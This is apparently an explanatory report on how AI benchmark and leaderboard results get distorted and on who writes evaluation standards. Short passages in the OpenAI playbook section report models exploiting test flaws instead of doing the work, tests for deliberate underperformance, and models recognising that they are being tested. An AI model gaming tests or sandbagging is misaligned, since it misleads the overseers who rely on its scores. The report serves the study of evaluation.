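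LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. As the table shows, the estimates differ so much because they imply different spreads in the variants' scores. The spread is about 5 points for an 11-point gain from 50 variants and about 27 points for a 50-point gain from 20.

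LMArena simulated identical models, so its estimate measures only luck. Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in quality, so their estimate also includes the benefit of finding a better one. In its technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected to combining the two effects, arguing that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

LMArena has the better argument about luck. In evenly matched battles, a model's win rate measured from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the leaderboard's scale, which is close to the spread that LMArena's estimate implies. LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical Cohere models had overlapping margins of error of roughly 20 points either way.

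But LMArena's answer doesn't address the unfairness. The "best" variant is the one that the leaderboard's voters prefer, and a developer with 27 attempts is more likely to find it than a rival with one. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that this advantage could let a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for the advantage of having more variants to choose from. They correct for luck only partly if the operator pools them with the old votes. With equal numbers of old and new votes, about half of the lucky gain would remain.

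### What private testing gave developers besides scores

Developers who test models on the leaderboard also receive users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from the definition of "open". The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately; the two groups total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

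Singh and colleagues estimated how much the data helped by training the same small model on three mixtures, containing 0%, 30% and 70% leaderboard material. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard's users. The win rate against a similar-sized Meta model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of leaderboard data increased. Scores on MMLU, an older test of knowledge across many subjects, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% in the same order, so the added data didn't improve the model's general knowledge.

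LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live leaderboard. This is fair, but the experiment still shows that a developer can raise a score substantially by training on material that resembles the test. A live test has some protection because users keep writing new prompts, but in the sample Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

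### How the leaderboard changed its rules

LMSYS (2024) announced in March of that year that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settled. Singh and colleagues later called this private testing policy undisclosed, but LMArena could fairly deny that it was secret. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

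In its first replies, LMArena stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. The blogger Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, because developers could still choose the best-scoring model to release and keep the other scores hidden. He argued that those scores would help the public judge how well each company builds models. Much of the record was hidden, as LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

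Arena has since changed several rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as preliminary until the public version has collected enough fresh votes. It also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models to users, while its official list of retired models included only 47. Developers can't stop the test of a public model once it starts.

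Developers can still test several variants in private and receive the results privately from the operator. An undated, apparently newer version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these arrangements. Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but neither version of the policy includes these changes. A reader can now see that a score is preliminary, but not how many other variants the developer tried.

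### Llama 4 Maverick

The 27 variants that Singh and colleagues traced to Meta came just before the company released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had openly labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed they could download the same one. When they tried the public version, they did not get the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

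LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of those rivals had been available for some time.

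Readers could tell from the word "experimental" that the model was unusual, but not that Meta had tuned it to please voters. Outsiders could discover how it differed from the ordinary model because Meta published the ordinary model's weights and LMArena published the transcripts. If the weights and transcripts had been private, users might have noticed only that the product seemed duller than its ranking suggested.

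The problem extended beyond one leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A reader who saw those scores side by side would have assumed that one model had all those strengths, though perhaps no single model did.

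LMArena updated its policies after the episode. Since at least April 2026, a developer that wants a leaderboard score at launch, before the model is generally available, has had to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, LMArena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses the kind of substitution that misled people about Maverick, but LMArena relies on the developer's word until someone notices a discrepancy.

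### Choosing the tests

A developer can test the same model it sells, report the scores accurately and still mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. By luck alone, its model should come out ahead on about ten. If the company publishes only those ten, its model will look better than the rival on every benchmark readers see.

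*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined which tests companies put in their launch announcements. The researchers collected 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. AIME 2025, a test based on a mathematics competition, was the most common, yet it appeared in fewer than half of the releases they analysed. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

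Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of how well a model acts as an agent. Two companies can therefore both claim to lead in "reasoning" based on tests that measure different things.

Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company that builds a test knows its format and can decide what counts as success. It may still have good reasons to build one, such as when existing tests have become too easy or don't cover what its customers do.

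The study covers press releases and company blogs but not the longer technical documents, where developers often report more results, including most of their safety tests. It also doesn't identify which results companies left out, and a benchmark that appears only once may be new or specialised. The figures therefore show that readers can rarely compare models across launch announcements, but not how often companies hid unfavourable results.

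Criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic problems, seemed to have little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the test's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only ones. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark came after that review. This looks like a failure of what Longino calls uptake.

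Wohnig and colleagues criticise the same benchmark because its organisers kept only questions that five selected models had failed. Two models might each solve half of a large pool of problems, with no link between which ones they solve. If a test maker keeps only the problems that the first model fails, the first model will score zero and the second about 50%, though neither is better. This kind of filter makes a test harder, but it also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against models that weren't used.

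### Choosing the settings

Two companies may report scores on the same benchmark without having run the same test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that *SWE-bench Pro* and *SWE-bench Verified* have similar names but contain different programming tasks. Different releases of Terminal-Bench, another test for AI agents, aren't directly comparable either. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, describes in *Why benchmarking is hard* how choices at every stage of a test can change the result, starting with the prompt that tells the model what to do.

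A model's score also depends on which answer formats the scoring software accepts. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, raised its scores for Llama 4 after it began to accept multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly but the software rejects one in ten of those answers because of their wording, the model scores 72%. A developer can find the format that suits its model and use it for the published score.

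An independent tester can also get a lower score than the developer because of the tester's own mistake. If a developer reports 80% and an independent tester reports 72%, the developer may have chosen settings that raised the score, or the tester's software may have misread correct answers. Only the full settings and transcripts would show which happened. Reporting templates that include fields for these details can help if the developer fills them in.

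### Who paid for FrontierMath

At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and highlighted its results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had created. OpenAI had funded the work, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the o3 launch, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). Readers who didn't know this could reasonably have taken FrontierMath for an outside group's test.

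The arrangement drew wide criticism after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In the discussion that followed, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader urged Epoch to get that agreement in writing. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems, still in development.

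Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, which Epoch kept for checking. Epoch also promised to try to tell future contributors more clearly who was paying, who could see their work and how it would be used. Our World in Data now states next to the FrontierMath scores it publishes that OpenAI funded the benchmark.

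The secrecy didn't make the problems any easier, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it argues that the deal invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. But a promise not to train on the problems doesn't stop a developer that has the answers from trying several versions of its model or its prompts and keeping whichever scores best, which brings back the selection effect.

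A holdout set can expose a large advantage but may miss a small one. Suppose a model solves 40% of the 250 problems that its developer has seen and 30% of the 50 that it hasn't. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 250 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a 10-point gap, so this result wouldn't settle whether the developer's access to the problems raised the model's score. Disclosing the funding would have been a simpler safeguard, because readers could then have waited for an independent test before relying on the score.

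### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders can look for contamination without seeing the training data. One way is to hide part of a published question and ask the model to supply it. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 recovered hidden answers from MMLU 57% of the time, well above chance. A capable model can infer some missing text from context, so the evidence is stronger when the model reproduces odd details or exact wording it could not have inferred.

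The order of a benchmark's questions can also suggest whether a model has seen them before. If a model has never seen the benchmark's file, it should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, provided that the order has no logic of its own. A tester can measure the probability the model assigns to the original order and to 99 random shuffles. A model that had not seen the file would have a one in a hundred chance of ranking the original first. However, the test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which a company that offers only black-box access may not reveal. It also works only if the model saw many of the questions in their original sequence.

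A tester can detect contamination in almost any model by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty and comparing the scores. In the earlier example, the model would score 64% on the leaked test and 60% on a fresh one. To make that four-point gap twice its standard error, the tester would need about 1,200 questions in each set. She would also need to show that the gap isn't just due to harder questions, which she can do by testing other models that are unlikely to have seen either set. If their scores drop by three points and the suspect model's drops by seven, harder questions don't explain the extra four points.

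Some tests use only material that appeared after the developer finished training the model. An outsider who relies on such a test has to trust the date the developer gives for the end of training and know that the developer hasn't updated the model since.

Each of these methods can provide evidence that a model has seen a test, but none can prove that it hasn't, because the model may have learned from paraphrases or translations that don't preserve the original wording. The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, but Wohnig and colleagues note that this requires at least partial knowledge of the data. Even a developer that ran the search would miss loose paraphrases.

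Selection leaves less evidence. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the company tested them on a public site, but they never saw the variants' scores, so they had to estimate the benefit of selection from simulations and their own models. When a company runs a benchmark on its own computers, outsiders can't count the attempts. They can test the released model with new questions to see whether the score holds up, but they can't learn from this how the developer arrived at it.

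Outsiders also can't tell why a score is missing. The Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2 have no reported result on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that many global developers use. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* concludes that their developers may never have run the test, or may have run it and kept the result private.

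## Who writes evaluation standards and who can change them

Readers could spot many distortions in evaluation results themselves if developers had to report every version they tested and every setting they tried, but no single body can write that rule for the whole industry. Formal standards organisations, government institutes, research consortia, companies and evaluators each write their own standards, and they differ in who may object to a draft and whether anyone has to answer the objection.

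### From proposal to published standard

The most formal way to set or change a standard is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on information technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. If the British body wants developers to report how many private versions of a model they tested, it submits a proposal, and the national bodies vote on whether to start work. Experts from those bodies write a draft, and the committee revises it after the national bodies comment. The draft passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A national body can appeal a decision to the committee and then to the governing boards above it. A researcher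 or campaign group has to work through a national committee.

ISO and IEC aim for consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any major interest. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, a defence of private AI standards, show that this definition may do little to protect a minority. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object, the other 85% can still declare consensus after a genuine effort to resolve the dispute. Voting by country can hide the dispute altogether. If 15% of each national committee objects and each committee votes with its majority, the international vote is unanimous.

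Mueller and Yoo suggest that a standards body could sort its participants into classes and require consensus within each. Civil society could then block a weak standard, but developers could also block a strong one, including the British proposal.

Other bodies use different procedures, many of them shorter:

| Body | Who proposes and approves a text | What outsiders can do | Work on AI evaluation |
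|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Join or lobby a national committee | Dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management and terminology |
| CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies | National members vote; the European Commission can request a standard | Join or lobby a national committee | Standards to support the EU AI Act |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | NIST staff | Comment on public drafts | Draft guide to automated benchmarks, January 2026 |
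| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Institute staff | Suggest changes to its open-source testing software | *Engineering Playbook*, 2026 |
| International Network | Its ten members | Attend some meetings | Guide to automated evaluation, July 2026 |
| MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers | Its working groups and members | Join a working group | AILuminate, a safety benchmark from December 2024 |
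| Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of frontier developers | Member companies | Publish criticism | Reports on capability tests and third-party assessments, 2025 |

Third-party evaluators have an association too, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent testing.

People who comment on a NIST draft have no vote on the final text. Governments can also redirect their institutes without consulting a committee. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the international network also dropped "Safety" from its name.

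Other organizations can build on a draft before its critics get an answer. The network based its July guide largely on NIST's January document, citing the initial public draft. A group that had asked NIST to change a passage might now have to persuade the network as well.

### What the international network agreed and left open

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide mainly for evaluators who run existing capability tests and score the answers automatically. Its members agreed that evaluators should always score different models with the same criteria and graders, but they were more flexible about how evaluators obtain the answers. An evaluator comparing how two models respond to a particular prompt should keep the prompt fixed, while one measuring the most that each model can do may adapt the prompt to each. Two evaluators can therefore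 both follow the guide and publish different scores for the same model on the same test. The guide tells them to record their settings, which should help readers understand the difference.

The members also caution that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can mark. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives good legal advice might end up using multiple-choice law questions. The guide recommends deciding deliberately whether to automate and considering whether automation changes what the test measures.

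In the glossary, the members call preregistration best practice. Evaluators who preregister write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model. This would make it harder to pick a threshold after seeing the score. But the steps for evaluators in the main text don't include preregistration.

The most important topic the members left out of scope is how to interpret results. An evaluator can follow every step and still have no agreed basis for calling a score dangerous or reassuring. The members also left out how to build new tests, test safeguards, measure a model's tendency to misbehave, and find out whether a model makes people better at a task. A government that wants to know whether a model would help an attacker needs several of these.

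Within the guide's scope, the members still haven't settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the members want evaluators to report any sign of recognition in a model's output. But they have no reliable way to measure recognition that doesn't appear in the output.

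Individual members have since proposed answers to some of these questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with light tests. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as models, and Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose. Each paper comes from one member and doesn't commit the other nine. The network plans to give particular attention to AI agents next.

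One piece of agreed advice could make evaluators too dependent on developers. To catch degraded versions of a model, the network tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. It suggests using the exploratory questions for this comparison, but there may be only two to five of them. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but a faulty version answers 60%. The faulty version will still get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. A larger sample would make the fault easier to detect, but it would not correct an inflated developer score. Evaluators who assume the published score is correct may keep adjusting their settings until they reproduce it.

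### A standard written by a company under test

Frontier developers also write guidance for the people who test their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers agents and safeguards, two of the subjects the network left out. OpenAI hopes it will inform national and international standards.

OpenAI wants evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports, because each claim needs a different harness. To show that a model can do something, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build. To show that one model outperforms another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and choose the harness or set of harnesses in advance. To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as hard as the relevant adversary would.

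The playbook has good evidence that these choices matter. When AISI raised a model's budget on a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also wants them to consider the expected cost of each success. If a model breaks into a system on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker pays about $2,500 per break-in, which may be cheap even though most attempts fail.

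A score can also be too high. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the raw results implied that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers found that the model had exploited flaws in some tests instead of doing the work, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such corrections, along with refusals, contamination, faulty questions and signs that a model underperformed on purpose.

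Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when the setting indicated that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but the answers alone would have been too reassuring. In 52% of these cases, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the control cases.

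OpenAI has mixed commercial interests in how its models are tested. Demanding tests of safeguards can embarrass the company, while tests that draw out a model's best performance can help it sell the model. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, which is sensible because customers use the models that way. Its suggestion to use the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models is harder to defend, because a model trained to work with Codex may have an advantage over one that has never used it.

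Nearly all the reporting duties in the playbook fall on evaluators. For example, they should look for contamination by checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task, but OpenAI doesn't promise to search its training data. It also doesn't propose that developers disclose how many versions they tested or which results they left out. Evaluators' reports should contain full details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but OpenAI doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is justified. The playbook also sets aside tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, as the network does.

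OpenAI knows a great deal about testing agents, so other bodies should take its advice seriously. But they should treat the playbook as one party's submission. A standards committee could adopt the playbook's rules on budgets and harnesses and add the developer duties it omits.

### Speed and expertise against capture

Mueller and Yoo would welcome companies' involvement. They argue that critics should compare private standards with real governments instead of an ideal regulator that doesn't exist. Government agencies struggle to hire experts when companies pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. Regulators also learn of developments late. EU officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system had a single purpose, then had to rework it after ChatGPT's release.

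Private standards can compete, so users can drop a bad one. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Governments would still enforce companies' promises, prevent anticompetitive conduct and step in if voluntary standards failed.

The argument from speed depends on which private body writes the standard. ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years. Since the 1980s, companies have moved faster by forming small consortia, but Abdu and Jacobs point out that these consortia saved time by skipping deliberation with other affected groups. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that openness slows a standards body down and that haste can shut people out. But they mainly compare private standards with binding regulation, and NIST's guide is neither. A government institute can publish a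 voluntary guide without going through the full lawmaking process.

Capture is the more serious problem. Large companies can pay specialists to work full-time on standards, while a civil rights group may struggle to send someone to a meeting. Mueller and Yoo reply that big companies also dominate lobbying and public consultations, and that companies have competing interests. The second point is somewhat persuasive for AI evaluation, because a business that builds a product on someone else's model wants to know whether it can trust the published scores, so it might support a rule that the model's developer opposes. But frontier developers are few, know the most about their models, and share an interest in keeping that information private.

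Mueller and Yoo also expect public anger and the threat of regulation to discourage companies from choosing a weak standard over a strict one. But a company that keeps its records private can adopt a strict standard, ignore it and still get the reputation for following it. Negligence law gives companies another reason to adopt standards, because a company that is sued can cite its compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. However, this also gives companies a reason to write lenient standards.

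Abdu and Jacobs argue that in other industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, companies and researchers release tests with little deliberation, and policymakers treat them as if they already had the authority of standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the standards metaphor. It also lets AI companies present themselves as experts on the subjects they test. A company that writes an evaluation about child safety or elections can seem qualified to decide what safety means in that area, even if nobody who works with children or runs elections had a say.

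Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on public statements, some of which can be read differently. They quote Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that testing was far less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars. They interpret this as a case for delaying regulation, but in the quoted passage Amodei asks for funding so that a system of tests and audits will work. The essay also doesn't establish how often policymakers accept a test because someone described it in the language of standards.

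Abdu and Jacobs want meaningful standards to come before evaluations. Mueller and Yoo's history of computer networking suggests a different order. In the 1980s ISO, backed by many governments, planned a set of network standards in advance, and the result was too complex to be practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, approved standards only after seeing working versions, and its standards prevailed. People who write AI standards may likewise need to try many tests before they know which ones should become standards. Abdu and Jacobs are right that a test still being tried out shouldn't carry the authority of a settled one. They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would resolve the political disputes, since it could give the evaluations more authority without settling whose goals they serve.

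Experts can reasonably settle many details by themselves, such as how to store logs or label versions. They are often right to do this quickly, because few people lose anything if they choose one sensible format over another. But decisions about which harms to test for, what score is too high and what developers may keep private affect people outside the industry, so they should go through a slower process in which objections from civil society can block a proposed standard.

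### Revising and retiring tests

A good test can become less useful after publication. Its questions may leak, models may all score near 100%, or the thing it measures may change. A benchmark written a few years ago to detect dangerous health advice might miss the bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic that has since become common online.

Changing a test makes old and new scores harder to compare. If last year's model scored 70% on the first version and this year's scores 65% on a harder second version, nobody can tell whether models improved until someone runs both on the same version. METR reran older models when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, and it announced the change. But an evaluator can rerun an old model only if its developer still provides access. The International Network recommends version numbers that separate major redesigns from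 small additions and bug fixes, so that readers at least know which scores they can compare.

Perhaps few benchmark creators update their benchmarks after publishing them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published because he expected models to learn the questions. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to.

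The participants who had created benchmarks lacked the time, money and, above all, information to maintain them. One had intended to keep improving his benchmark but had little reason to continue because he never found out whether anyone used it. Another needed fresh data that was hard to obtain. Participants in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on users' conversations and feedback, and on colleagues who attacked the models to find weaknesses, and kept adapting these methods. Developers therefore hold much of the evidence that could show whether a public benchmark still matches real use, and the people who maintain the benchmark may never see it.

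Five interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and relied on participants' accounts of their own work. But the finding fits a wider gap they describe. Benchmark creators have no convention for warning users that a benchmark is out of date, as software developers do for programs. Others can keep citing a benchmark long after its questions have leaked or its subject has changed. Li and colleagues want researchers and companies to agree on when to update or retire a benchmark, and suggest NIST could collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass it to their creators.

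Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, propose that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone confirms that it still works. A test's supporters would then have to make the case for keeping it, whereas now critics have to persuade people to stop using a bad one. The continued popularity of Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse criticised its answers suggests how hard that is.

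Gasser and colleagues want regulators, auditors or standards organisations to watch for four warning signs: a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, evidence of contamination, and a gap between rising scores and real-world results. The first two are visible in public scores, though leading models may score alike because they have similar abilities. Checking the other two often requires developers' private records. A reviewer without those records could renew a test that no longer works.

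The argument for expiry dates doesn't depend on the article's most dramatic claim, that AI models adapt to a test while taking it. A model can change its behaviour if it recognises a test, but its weights normally stay fixed during one. Developers usually adapt models to a test later, when they train the next version. That takes longer, so a review every year or so could still catch some of the test's decay.

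### The proposed European taskforce

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a group of independent experts to write standards for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI) under the EU AI Act and update them regularly, for example once a year. The group would also vet third-party evaluators and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those that developers ran themselves.

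The proposal aimed for tests with internal validity (results are correct for the test as run), external validity (results predict behaviour elsewhere), reproducibility (others can get the same result), and portability (different organisations can run the test on their own systems without rebuilding it). To make this possible, developers would commit to giving the taskforce detailed records, white-box access, and either their training data or a description of it. Few other bodies that write evaluation standards are entitled to so much private information.

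Paskov and colleagues also considered how the taskforce might fail. It might be unable to match industry salaries, and its procedures might be too slow. Extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators when the field badly needs them. Officials might become complacent because standards existed, even if nobody knew how well they worked.

Under the proposal, the taskforce could sit within either of two bodies, both of which the EU has since set up. One is the Scientific Panel, for which the Commission began recruiting in June 2025. In June 2026 it appointed 60 experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The other is the Advisory Forum, whose members come from universities, civil society and companies of different sizes, according to CADE's *European Commission appoints expert bodies to support AI Act enforcement*.

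These appointments didn't create the taskforce. The Scientific Panel advises the Commission's AI Office on evaluation methods and can alert it to systemic risks, but advising is a weaker power than writing standards and auditing results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires three of the proposal's four aims: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It doesn't require the fourth, portability, which would make it easiest for outsiders to rerun a developer's test. The Advisory Forum may set up sub-groups, so it could still create a taskforce. But companies have seats on the forum, whereas members of the Scientific Panel must be independent of the industry.

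## Who controls tests in which many parties take part

People can comment on how a test should work by joining a standards forum, and they can help carry one out by taking part in a joint testing exercise. But they can write a test's questions and mark its answers without having any say over which harms it covers, how it is scored or whether it is run again. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten tasks for an international test of AI agents, and Singapore's institute ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish contributing to an evaluation from having authority over it.

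### Authority over design and over infrastructure

The researchers call their framework PAAI, after its four dimensions: Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. They divide power into two kinds. Design authority is control over what a test covers and how it works, including what counts as harm, which metrics to use and how to analyse the results. Someone who only adds tasks, data or translations to another group's framework has a weaker form of design authority. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs.

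Access means the terms on which evaluators get these resources, such as how long they can use them and whether they can run the model themselves. Adequacy includes a test's technical rigour and how well it fits the setting where people will use the AI. Independence means being able to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without the approval or goodwill of whoever supplies the resources. Co-author credit doesn't count towards independence.

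The two kinds of authority combine in four ways:

| Configuration | Who has design authority | Who has infrastructure authority | African projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly or entirely others | Others | 4 | A Barcelona team tested its ultrasound model on scans from hospitals in five African countries |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the project used none | 5 | African researchers built Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and ran it with free OpenAI credits |
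| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to pay for its tests of speech recognition |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | 0 | The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed |

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues looked for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They started with more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Using public documents, three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They rated independence as none, minimal, partial or high. Four projects didn't fit this scale, for example because no African researcher had helped design or analyse the test.

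Four African teams led the design of their tests without fully controlling the infrastructure, and all had partial independence. Only two other teams had high independence: Sunbird AI and the South African universities behind SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing whether models recognise sentiment. Adan and colleagues conclude that leading the design was never enough on its own to give a team more than partial independence.

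The researchers acknowledge that their definitions create part of this link, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But the definitions create nearly all of it. The researchers define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team with only design authority automatically fits that definition, so it could not have been rated higher.

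The researchers also seem to have coded infrastructure inconsistently. Under their rule, a team that relies on a provider's free credits has partial authority over infrastructure. They applied this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits, but coded three other projects that relied on such credits as having no infrastructure authority.

The projects are more useful as evidence of how evaluators keep or lose control. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of support. None of the five benchmarking projects documented having more computing power than its current work needed, so these teams may be unable to test next year's models. But evaluators can keep control without much money. Sunbird needed about 20 hours of processor time for its study, and the SAfriSenti team used university computers and paid cloud services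 without outside funding. The Barcelona team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card, so hardware costs don't explain why the African hospitals supplied only scans.

Adan and colleagues caution that the 12 projects aren't a representative sample, that companies don't disclose the contracts behind some of them, and that a role missing from the documents may still have existed. They also compared the projects with AEF-1, the evaluators' standard of minimum conditions. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator was documented as meeting all of those conditions, though the researchers suspect few academic evaluations anywhere would be.

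### Kenya and Canada in the joint exercises

To check whether the pattern was specific to places with few resources, the researchers also coded each institute's role in three exercises by the International Network. This produced 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, which the United States did not join. Seven records contain no role because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

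| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran models | What Kenya did | What Canada did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One Meta model on three benchmarks | United States, UK, Singapore | Not documented | Not documented |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Marked and analysed Kiswahili responses | Translated, marked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi |
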